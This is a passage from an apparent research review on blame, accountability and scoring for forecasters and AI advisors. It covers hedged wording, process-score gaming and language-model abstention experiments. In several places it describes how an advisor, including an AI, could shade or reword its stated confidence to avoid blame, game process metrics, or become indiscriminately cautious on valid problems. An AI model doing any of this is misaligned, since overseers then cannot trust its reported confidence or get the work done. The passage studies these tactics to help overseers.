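The team repeated the experiment with 601 people and the figures 25% and 75%. The pattern was the same, with smaller gaps of 0.80 and 0.46. They also checked whether people take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible, which would make the forecast look like a bigger mistake when the event happened. Participants translated the word as 48% on average, far above 25%. "Unlikely" stood out because people took it as clearer advice not to buy.

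The researchers concluded that the size of a forecast's numerical error hardly matters to people once they have considered whether the implied advice was good. Their design gives this only weak support. The numerical forecasts were 25% or 75%, so the error was always either 0.25 or 0.75, and the larger error always put the forecast on the wrong side of 50%. The results therefore can't show whether people forgive a failed 60% forecast more readily than a failed 90% one, as they would have to for an advisor to reduce blame by understating its confidence.

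### Whether blame follows credibility

Jenkins and colleagues asked about trust and expertise but not blame, and the stock experiments mixed blame with other ratings. Blame may not rise as credibility falls. In an experiment in Oregon, 81 people, mostly students, read that a bomb on a passenger ship in New York had killed more than 900 people. They then read an intelligence report from three weeks earlier that described the threat and, in some versions, gave it a low probability. How much they blamed the analysts was only weakly correlated with how credible they found them (−0.16), and a correlation that weak could be chance in a group of that size.

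In the stock experiments, ratings of blame, accuracy and trust did move together, but the advice turned out well for some participants and badly for others, which would push all three ratings in the same direction. In the Oregon experiment the bomb always went off, so the outcome could not have this effect. People may think an analyst is competent and still want somebody to answer for 900 deaths.

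Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) asked about blame directly in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*. Participants who judged mock intelligence forecasts in hindsight tended to blame the source less, and find it more credible, when the forecast gave a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Jenkins and colleagues found no such advantage in credibility for ranges, so the effect may depend on the subject or on how the forecaster presents the range.

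An advisor can honestly give a range when the evidence won't support anything narrower. But a range also makes the forecast easier to defend whatever happens. An analyst who put the chance of an attack "between 1% and 10%" can point to the 10% after an attack, or to the 1% after a year without one. An overseer can accept the range, ask for a best estimate within it, and score that estimate.

### The same forecast stated the other way round

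An advisor can also choose which outcome to mention. "A 70% chance that the plan succeeds" and "a 30% chance that it fails" are the same forecast and receive the same score under every scoring rule. Seven experiments tested whether people also treat them the same way.

In the opening experiment, 112 Americans read about a student who had predicted a football game between universities A and B. Half read that the student had given A a 70% chance of winning, and the rest read that the student had given B a 30% chance. B won. Of those who read the 70% version, 52% called the prediction wrong, compared with 21% of those who read the 30% version. The 70% group also rated the prediction as less accurate, at 3.34 on a nine-point scale compared with 4.91. The gap in accuracy ratings was almost the same among 75 students in Beijing who read a basketball version.

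Another of the experiments varied the result too. It concerned a student vote on bus passes, and 124 people rated the accuracy of a prediction on a seven-point scale. Their average ratings were:

| Prediction | Proposal passed | Proposal failed |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance that it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance that it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

A forecaster can make its ratings almost independent of what happens by naming the outcome it doesn't expect. Suppose the 70% is right, so that seven proposals in ten pass. Over the whole record, the "70% pass" wording would get an average rating of 0.7 × 5.97 + 0.3 × 2.64 = 4.97, and the evasive "30% fail" wording would get about 3.78. But if the overseer looks only at failures, the "70% pass" wording gets 2.64 and the "30% fail" wording gets 3.74. Reviewing only failures thus encourages this kind of hedge, just as it encourages advisors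 to shade their numbers.

The wording can even make a worse forecast look better. In a further experiment, one analyst gave a company an 80% chance of going public, and another gave it a 15% chance of not going public. The company stayed private. The first analyst had given that outcome a 20% chance and the second only 15%, so the first did slightly better. Yet 56 of 85 people said the second had made the better predictions. People who chose the first analyst scored higher on a test of numerical skill (5.4 out of 8, against 4.4). The preference for the worse forecast disappeared when the better one came first.

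The overseer can easily remove this hedge by requiring every forecast to state the chance of the same thing, such as the plan succeeding, or by converting the forecasts to that form before anyone compares them with results.

### Rewarding the forecaster who picked the winner

People often judge a forecast by whether it named the right winner, even if another forecast came closer to the result. In one experiment, a forecaster predicted that Winters would win an election by nine points, and a rival predicted that the opponent, Lester, would win by one. Winters won by two. The first forecaster had missed by seven points and the rival by three, but participants rated the first forecaster higher, even though they knew that luck had played a part. Two weeks before the election, there was a 60% chance of rain in the area where most of Winters' supporters lived. Rain would have kept many of them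 at home, but none fell.

The same tendency appeared across fifteen experiments, including some in which participants had money at stake. It weakened when the researchers made it matter less who won. Moving a forecast closer to 50% doesn't protect a forecaster from judges like these, because the forecaster has still picked a winner.

The preference is sometimes sensible. A donor who wants to back the next mayor needs to know who will win, and may not care by how much. A critic of the election experiment pointed out that the story apparently didn't mention whether the forecasters had taken the rain into account. If the first forecaster had, and still predicted a comfortable win for Winters, participants could reasonably have seen some skill in that prediction.

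But paying for a forecast that proved useful is different from choosing whom to consult next. Even the donor should consult whoever is most likely to name the next winner, and in a close race, naming the last winner may have taken little more than luck. The researchers therefore argue that an outcome isn't good evidence of skill just because it is important.

### When the result changes the verdict on the reasoning

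Results also affect how people judge the thinking behind a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five experiments with undergraduates, published in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate, and students rated the physician's thinking as better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. Generally, a bad result also made decision-makers seem less competent and made students less willing to let them decide on their behalf. Those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, even though outcomes did affect them.

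The students knew that they had all the relevant information the physician had, so the patient's death was not evidence that the physician had overlooked a symptom or made up a figure. But when an overseer sees only "90%" and a failed plan, the failure is some evidence against the advisor. Losing trust is a bias when the loss is larger than that evidence supports, or when a reviewer who has the whole file still rates the reasoning lower because of the result.

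Outcome bias is especially unfair to forecasters who state their uncertainty honestly. If people treat a patient's death as proof of bad thinking, a physician who explained the 8% risk gets no credit for the warning.

### Responsibility and trust when the advisor is an AI

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money to study how people divide responsibility between an AI that gives bad advice and the person who acts on it. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some of them first read advice from GPT-4 or from a person, urging one of the options. Then 633 Americans judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on each punishment, and each point spent cost the decision-maker three.

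Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice and 6.12 when the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment was nearly the same whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33) or a human (4.35).

The judges also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the advisor). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they gave human advisors 38 and AI advisors 36. People evidently hold an AI advisor partly responsible, almost as much as a human one. The scale may have encouraged this, because it made the judges split a fixed total between the decision-maker and the advisor. The judges also could not punish the advisor, so the experiment measured how much advice shields the person who takes it. Nor did the advice contain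 a forecast. It recommended one of two options whose results everyone knew, so the advisor had no uncertainty to express.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how trust changes as an AI's errors accumulate. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about.

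Among students the model had always advised correctly, 95% switched to its answer, as did 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time. Even among students it had advised wrongly four times in a row, 61% switched, compared with the roughly 40% who might have done so by chance. The students had noticed the errors, and those whose model had always been wrong rated it as much less reliable, but they were still willing to believe it when they had no firm view of their own.

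When people weren't told how the advice turned out, a good record gave the AI no advantage. Consistently wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time, and consistently right ones 38%. An overseer can't rely on users to detect a bad advisor without that feedback. The fourth experiment gave people feedback and compared language models with human advisors. People trusted the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a record of good advice helped the models more than it helped the humans.

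The students were also poor at explaining the errors. After the first experiment, those with the always-wrong model rated how likely it was that the errors were accidental and that somebody had told the model to mislead them. They found the two explanations about equally plausible, with average ratings of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers. If people can't distinguish mistakes from deception after four straight errors, they will probably find it even harder to tell whether a stated 70% is honest or strategic.

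Neither Leib and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues varied how uncertain the AI said it was and then measured blame. The experiments on human forecasters therefore offer only indirect evidence on whether saying "70% likely" protects an AI advisor from blame, and they could mislead in either direction. People may forgive a machine less because they expect more precision from it, or forgive it more because they assume its percentage comes from a calculation. A direct test would describe the same failed plan to everyone, attribute the advice to a person or an AI, vary the forecast from 60% through 90% to a guarantee, and ask about blame separately from trust.

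### How much protection a hedge gives

The best-supported way for an advisor to reduce blame is to give a number for the outcome the advisor thinks less likely, such as "a 30% chance of failure". The advisor is then blamed less after a surprise but gets less credit when things go as expected. Giving a range may reduce blame further. Saying "unlikely" protects the advisor less than saying "20%" if the event happens, and "likely" does no better or worse than "70%".

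None of these experiments tested the vaguest words, such as "could", "might" or "a fair chance". Jenkins and colleagues expect that forecasters who say "a chance", which points towards the event happening, would be judged about as well as those who say "20%", but they didn't test this. Pundits who rely on "could" may be right that it protects them. The results for "unlikely" don't contradict them, because "unlikely" commits the speaker to one outcome being more probable and "could" hardly does.

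Ratings of forecasters in hypothetical stories may also overstate how much wording matters in practice. Jenkins and colleagues asked participants whether they would evacuate the city if they heard the same forecast again, and how much they would pay for home insurance. The wording of the earlier forecast made no overall difference to either answer. Leib and colleagues similarly found that people assigned slightly different responsibility to AI and human advisors but didn't punish the decision-makers differently. The evacuation answers are limited evidence, because someone may evacuate to be safe, whatever they think of the expert.

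The invented forecasters are also strangers who make only one forecast. They never get to say that events with a 30% chance do happen, and nobody asks them how they reached the number. A real overseer hears the advisor's defence, may have relied on the advisor for years, and will lose good advice by dismissing the advisor unfairly. The overseer may also have superiors or voters who want someone to blame. None of this applies to participants in an online experiment, so the experiments can show which wordings people forgive more easily, but not how often hedging keeps a real advisor from being dismissed.

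## Experiments on how accountability changes forecasters

Advisors usually know they will be judged, and they may change their forecasts because of it. A company that promises to review every failed plan might get more careful research, or the same research with less confident forecasts. Psychologists study this by telling some people that they will have to answer for their judgments, then comparing them with people who won't have to or who will have to answer for something else.

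How people respond to accountability depends partly on what they know about their audience. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises Tetlock's early findings. People who knew the view of the person they answered to moved their own judgments towards it and were more inclined to rationalise decisions they had already made (defensive bolstering). People who didn't know the view thought in more vigilant and complex ways. An overseer who wants an advisor's real opinion of a plan should therefore withhold their own until the advisor has answered.

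*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, attended by professionals from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Why laboratory researchers favoured process accountability

Many researchers concluded that it is better to hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment than for how it turns out. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments, and later papers cite it for the view that judging people on results tends to have bad side effects. One side effect, identified in *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992), was that people who had to answer for results became more committed to a losing course of action. For example, a manager might put more money into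 a failing product because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Tetlock and Mellers see the same risk in forecasters, who may defend a bad early forecast as right about everything except the timing.

*Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) examined stated probabilities directly. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), process accountability improved calibration in one of the 1996 experiments and discrimination, which is close to resolution, in another. It didn't improve overall accuracy in either, and it made people more likely to use irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without guidance.

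De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) showed in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In the first experiment, described in detail in de Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*, 131 students learned over 120 rounds to predict how popular different mobile phones would be with elderly customers, seeing the true figure after each prediction. Some expected an interview about how they had made their predictions, and the rest expected a score for accuracy. In the simple version of the task, each feature of a phone, such as its colour, added a fixed amount to its popularity. In the complex version, a feature could help or hurt depending on the others. Students who expected the interview predicted better than the others in the simple version, but no better in the complex one.

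These students also reported working more systematically, rating themselves 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.54 for those who expected an accuracy score. They reported this in both versions, so their extra effort helped only where it was useful to analyse one feature at a time. In a second experiment, with 87 students, process accountability in the simple task helped only those who had scored low on a test of analytical reasoning. An overseer whose advisor already analyses evidence carefully may gain little by asking for explanations.

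Hoffmann and her co-authors tested something close to a random review of cases. In two experiments, 254 people learned to judge how toxic invented bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice judgments clearly enough for someone else to reproduce them, and didn't know in advance which 20. Justifying judgments didn't change people's accuracy or strategies, and people who explained themselves better weren't reliably more accurate.

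People became slightly less confident just after justifying a judgment, although their judgments were no worse and apparently no better. Here the extra doubt was probably warranted, because participants tended to underestimate how far off they were. All participants also earned money for accuracy, so the results show only that requiring explanations on top of this reward did no good. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier experiments because outcome accountability, the usual comparison, made people perform worse.

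The evidence from aviation is weaker than it looks. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) as showing that pilots improvise better under outcome accountability than under process accountability. But in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment as a comparison of 80 students who performed simulated flight tasks with or without an automated monitoring aid. It didn't vary accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did vary accountability among professional pilots in *Automation bias*, and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt more accountable performed better, but the researchers found this afterwards, and more careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

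*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments, including the one by Chang and colleagues. Overall, neither outcome nor process accountability led to clearly better performance. Performance was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, and 0.96 higher under process accountability in the three with simple tasks.

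This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Results varied widely even within the two groups of tasks. Sharon and colleagues classed one experiment with 87 students as complex, but it seems to be de Langhe's second, in which about half the students had the simple task. They also list the same sample sizes for Chang and colleagues' tournament and for an unrelated experiment, which is probably a copying error.

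Other work also finds both benefits and harms. RSM (2020), a business school's account of its own research, describes an experiment in which process accountability led to better decisions on average. Hall (2015), a broader review, reports that accountability has both reduced and amplified cognitive biases, and links it to harms including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

### A ten-month test with real forecasts

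Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the researchers already knew. Chang and colleagues instead used the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. That year ran from August 2014 to June 2015, and 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014. They could change their probabilities until a question closed. Nearly all had university degrees, and 39% had taken part the year before.

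The researchers randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, and to work alone or in teams. Everyone first took a 90-minute course that taught them to look for base rates, adjust forecasts as news arrived and learn from past mistakes. The outcome group's only goal was accuracy, and they could ignore the course. They received a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score for the quality of their forecasting, and the researchers promised that bad luck on a question wouldn't lower it. The hybrid group received both scores, which counted equally.

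The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it was based on forecasters' behaviour: how often they updated their forecasts on each question, how many links they put in their written justifications, how many news stories they clicked on, and how many "key comments" (justifications that forecasters themselves had marked as especially useful) they wrote. Chang and colleagues chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the first three years of the tournament. They explained the general method to forecasters but not exactly what they were counting.

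The second half came from ratings by trained forecasters from outside the experiment. On average, about eleven of them read each justification and rated it from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well it applied the course. They did not see the writer's name or probability estimate.

Chang and colleagues compared the regimes by averaging the forecasts in each group and scoring the averages. Their version of the Brier score counts both outcomes of a question, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. A group with no accountability and a second outcome group used a separate website.

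| Accountability | Main experiment | Separate website |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.41 |
| Process | 0.33 | – |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | – |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Outcome, without the course | 0.27 | – |

Chang and colleagues had expected the process group to do better at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common errors. Instead, the process group's average forecast was about 0.02 worse than the outcome group's even at the start. The gap grew by 0.04 between the opening and closing of a typical question, but by only about 0.01 over the whole season. Most of the growth therefore came from differences in how well the groups responded to news about a question they were already following.

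Individual scores fit better with the idea that the outcome group gradually learned to forecast. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were equally accurate on early questions, but those in the process group fell behind on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Outside forecasters changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time after reading a justification from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. In every group, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same size. A company that reads its advisors' reasoning would therefore benefit from asking for good explanations. But it shouldn't choose among advisors by how convincing they are, because the most persuasive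 group was also the least accurate.

### What the tournament left uncertain

The comparison with no accountability is the weakest part of the design, and the article's accounts of it conflict. Chang and colleagues say in their description of the participants that they randomly assigned newcomers on the separate website to either outcome accountability or none. But when they report the results, they say that assignment to the no-accountability group was not random and that the two groups were poorly matched.

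Even if the assignment was random, the groups differed in more than accountability. The group without accountability had no training and received no feedback on its forecasts. Chang and colleagues checked the effect of training in the main experiment, where outcome forecasters who had skipped the course did as well as those who had taken it. They did not similarly check the effect of feedback, and Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration. The difference between 0.41 and 0.28 may therefore be due to people learning from their scores, whether or not they feel accountable to anyone. This matters less to an overseer who plans to introduce scores and accountability together, but it undermines the article's estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability.

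The comparison among the three main regimes is much stronger, because people were assigned at random and all of those compared had taken the same course. But more people dropped out under process accountability. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the remaining groups were less closely matched.

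The process score may also have rewarded the wrong things. In earlier years, forecasters who added more links tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they had read more. But once links earn points, forecasters can add them just for the points, without reading anything. Team members could also gain points for long forum posts and for up-voting teammates' comments. Keeping the exact formula secret made the score harder to exploit but also harder to learn from. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest reason to use them did worst. Good forecasters may use the guidelines because they are already skilled, in which case rewarding others for imitating them won't make those others equally accurate.

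Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only one version of each regime. A process review that gave faster feedback, or explained what was wrong with each forecast, might have done better. They also tested only one hybrid, which based half the score on process and half on outcome. Tetlock and Mellers describe another from finance, in which traders earn more for higher returns but must stay within risk limits. A trader who breaks those limits can be fired even if the trades were profitable. An overseer could similarly reward an advisor for accuracy alone while requiring it to cite its evidence.

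Outcome accountability also had favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote the questions and each one had a clear answer within months. Division managers at H. J. Heinz had more control over how their results looked. Tetlock and Mellers describe how these managers, who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An advisor that can influence which plans count as successes could inflate its accuracy score in the same way.

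### Accuracy, effort and honesty

Accountability can change how good an advisor's beliefs are, how hard it works to form them, and how faithfully it reports them. A Brier score combines all three. If two groups held equally good beliefs but one misreported every probability by about 16 percentage points, that group's score on yes-or-no questions would be 0.05 worse on the tournament's scale. The process and outcome groups differed by that amount, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the process group knew less or reported its beliefs less faithfully.

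Chang and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of groups and individuals. The gap between process and outcome forecasters was much smaller for individuals, at 0.018, and it disappeared when they used the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Averaging members' forecasts improves a group's Brier score by an amount that depends only on how much the members disagree. Process forecasters may therefore have disagreed less, either because they conformed to the same guidelines or because they all stayed closer to 50%. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the group and individual figures come from different calculations.

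Researchers have measured effort only indirectly. De Langhe relied on students' own accounts. Häusser and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation*, asked 147 people to generate product ideas and found that process accountability made them take longer, while outcome accountability reduced the number of ideas. Chang and colleagues counted updates, links and clicks, and concluded that people under process and hybrid accountability followed the guidelines more diligently. But a forecaster could earn points for updating without doing useful research, by moving a forecast from 60% to 61% and back.

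Nobody measured honesty in the tournament, so it can only be inferred from the incentives. The Brier score gave outcome forecasters a reason to be honest, although their rankings may have tempted some to gamble. Hybrid forecasters had half as strong a reason, because the raters never saw the probability and so couldn't reward or punish it. Process forecasters gained nothing by reporting an honest probability instead of shading it.

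Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between accountability that changes how analysts think and accountability that changes only what they say they think. They illustrate the difference with three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. The first raises the alarm on slight evidence, the second only on strong evidence, and the third falls in between. Pressure to avoid missing a threat can make the second analyst behave like the first. That analyst will then miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, and an overseer who counts only the missed threats will see an improvement even though the analyst is no better at telling the countries apart.

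The calibration results of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates don't settle the question either. Better calibration could mean that people thought harder about what they didn't know, or that they had been overconfident and lowered their stated confidence to be safe. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask forecasters for a confidential probability, with payment set by a proper scoring rule, and then for one that their overseer will see. If the two probabilities differ, the forecaster is adjusting the second for the overseer. Comparing the confidential forecasts of people under different accountability regimes would show whether accountability had changed their beliefs.

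### Which mechanisms need a human

Some of the explanations researchers have offered for these results assume feelings that an AI advisor may not have, most clearly fear of evaluation. The usual account is that people under outcome accountability become anxious when they can't control the results, and people under process accountability become self-conscious about how they think. These explanations come from research on human stress and attention, and the experiments don't show that they apply to AI systems.

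An AI advisor could still understate its confidence without feeling any fear. A developer who trained it on reprimands for confident failures would be rewarding the same understatement that anxiety might cause in a person.

The handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* criticises earlier experiments for ignoring what employees infer from an accountability system about their relationship with the people who judge them. Tetlock and Mellers note that people who distrust an organisation tend to demand outcome accountability for it, so employees may take a new emphasis on results as an insult, and might then leave or do the minimum. This reaction depends on human feelings, although a language model might imitate it if it had learned to do so from human writing.

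Conformity transfers more easily to AI systems, because it doesn't require a wish for approval. If a developer rewards answers that follow a checklist or agree with the person grading them, training will favour such answers, whatever produces them. Defensive bolstering might also appear in an AI system, for instance if graders prefer answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. The overseer can then give the updated evidence, without the original forecast, to a fresh copy of the system, a remedy that doesn't exist for people.

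Chang and colleagues attribute the outcome group's success mainly to trial and error. Its members were free to try different strategies and keep the ones that worked. An AI advisor can do this only if lessons from one forecast carry over to the next, for example because the developer retrains it on its scored forecasts or because it keeps a record of its results and consults it. Otherwise, it will approach the hundredth warehouse plan as it approached the first, and telling it that only accuracy counts won't teach it which strategies work. The overseer can still learn from the scores and replace the advisor with a better one.

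Process measures may be even less reliable for AI advisors than they were for the tournament's forecasters. A person who includes ten relevant links has probably spent time finding them, which is why links correlated with accuracy, but a language model can produce a long justification with ten links in seconds. An overseer who wants evidence of effort would need to check something harder to fake, such as whether the linked pages support the forecast and, as with the floor survey, whether the forecast changes without them.

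## How language models respond when told how they will be scored

The people in those experiments knew whether someone would score their accuracy or their reasoning. An overseer can tell an AI advisor the same thing in one sentence of a prompt. If the advisor acts on that information, the overseer can choose how sure the advisor must be before it answers. Researchers have tested this mainly on questions with known answers, where the uncertainty is about what the model knows and the usual hedge is "I don't know".

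### Why guessing pays, and how a penalty changes that

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam on which students lose nothing by bluffing. If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better way to score whenever the chance is above zero. If two models know the same things, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher score.

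As an example, the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) updates the argument by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Judging models by accuracy also gives developers a reason to reject improvements. When the researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28 under a rule deducting a point for each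 error.

Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a chance p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. The overseer can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

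This rule gives an overseer less information than a Brier score does. A model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer, so the overseer learns only that each was more than 75% sure.

### Abstaining more and abstaining at the right threshold

Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 100 questions. Its confidence in its answer is 95% on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 20% on the rest.

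| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 30 | −40 |
| Answers when at least 70% sure | 59 | 11 | 48 | 26 |
| Answers only when 95% sure | 38 | 2 | 36 | 32 |
| Answers 40 questions picked at random | 26 | 14 | 12 | −16 |
| Answers nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that answers only when it is 95% sure and one that picks 40 questions at random to answer abstain equally often, but their scores differ by 48 points when the penalty for an error is 3. An overseer who looked only at how often they abstained couldn't tell them apart. To follow the scoring rule, a model also has to answer more questions when the penalty is lower. One that always answers only its 40 surest questions does best when the penalty is 3, but misses 12 points it could have earned when the penalty is 1.

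According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a model complying with a confidence threshold must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon also uses a check that doesn't require knowing how confident the model is. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, unless the threshold itself changed the model's belief.

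### Whether higher stakes produce more abstention

Kalai and colleagues put all the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, worded as credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and stating the rule improved their scores. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score was 0.02 without the rule in the prompt and 0.22 with it. But the models still abstained too little at the 75% and 90% thresholds, where all four scored worse than if they had said "I don't know" to every question.

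Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that telling models the penalty for errors had almost no effect on whether they answered. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The prompt included a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for errors and asked for a confidence level with each answer. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made hardly any difference.

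Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty for wrong answers. Their standard prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. After every abstention, they asked the model for its best guess so they could count how many wrong and right answers it had held back.

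They then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The table shows the confidence that each set of payoffs requires and GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many of them obscure.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers held back | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
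| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never worthwhile | 78% | 68% |

The hundredfold penalty had almost no effect. The larger reward for abstaining had a strong effect, but it should have been stronger. Saying "I don't know" scored 40 points and a right answer scored 1, so a model maximizing its score would always abstain. GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of its right answers. It ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it may have done little of the arithmetic.

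In Moon's experiments, stricter scoring sometimes made models more willing to answer. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 trivia questions, using the same wording as Kalai and colleagues. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. The models declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for the worst version.

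### How much the wording matters

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. This increase doesn't by itself show that the models had become properly cautious, because with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. The line also raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

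Other small changes also had large effects. At the same 75% threshold, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold or points, produced 55% abstention.

Zong and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. It answered 45% with their full prompt, which combined the payoffs with a request for a confidence figure and five principles about truthfulness and humility. With that prompt, it withheld 69% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones. The request for a confidence figure seems to matter, because when they dropped it for GPT-5 mini, the model answered 25% of the questions instead of 56% and became worse at choosing which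 ones to decline.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave twelve models a task closer to professional advice: engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In about half the problems, the stated load or speed would have destroyed the part, so the right reply was "cannot solve". In one prompt, they told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% sure, with 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve".

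With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and Claude Opus 5 rejected all 18, up from 9. Neither rejected any valid disks. But Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 valid beams. The same sentence made some models more discerning and made Haiku indiscriminately cautious, a difference that showed only in the results on valid problems.

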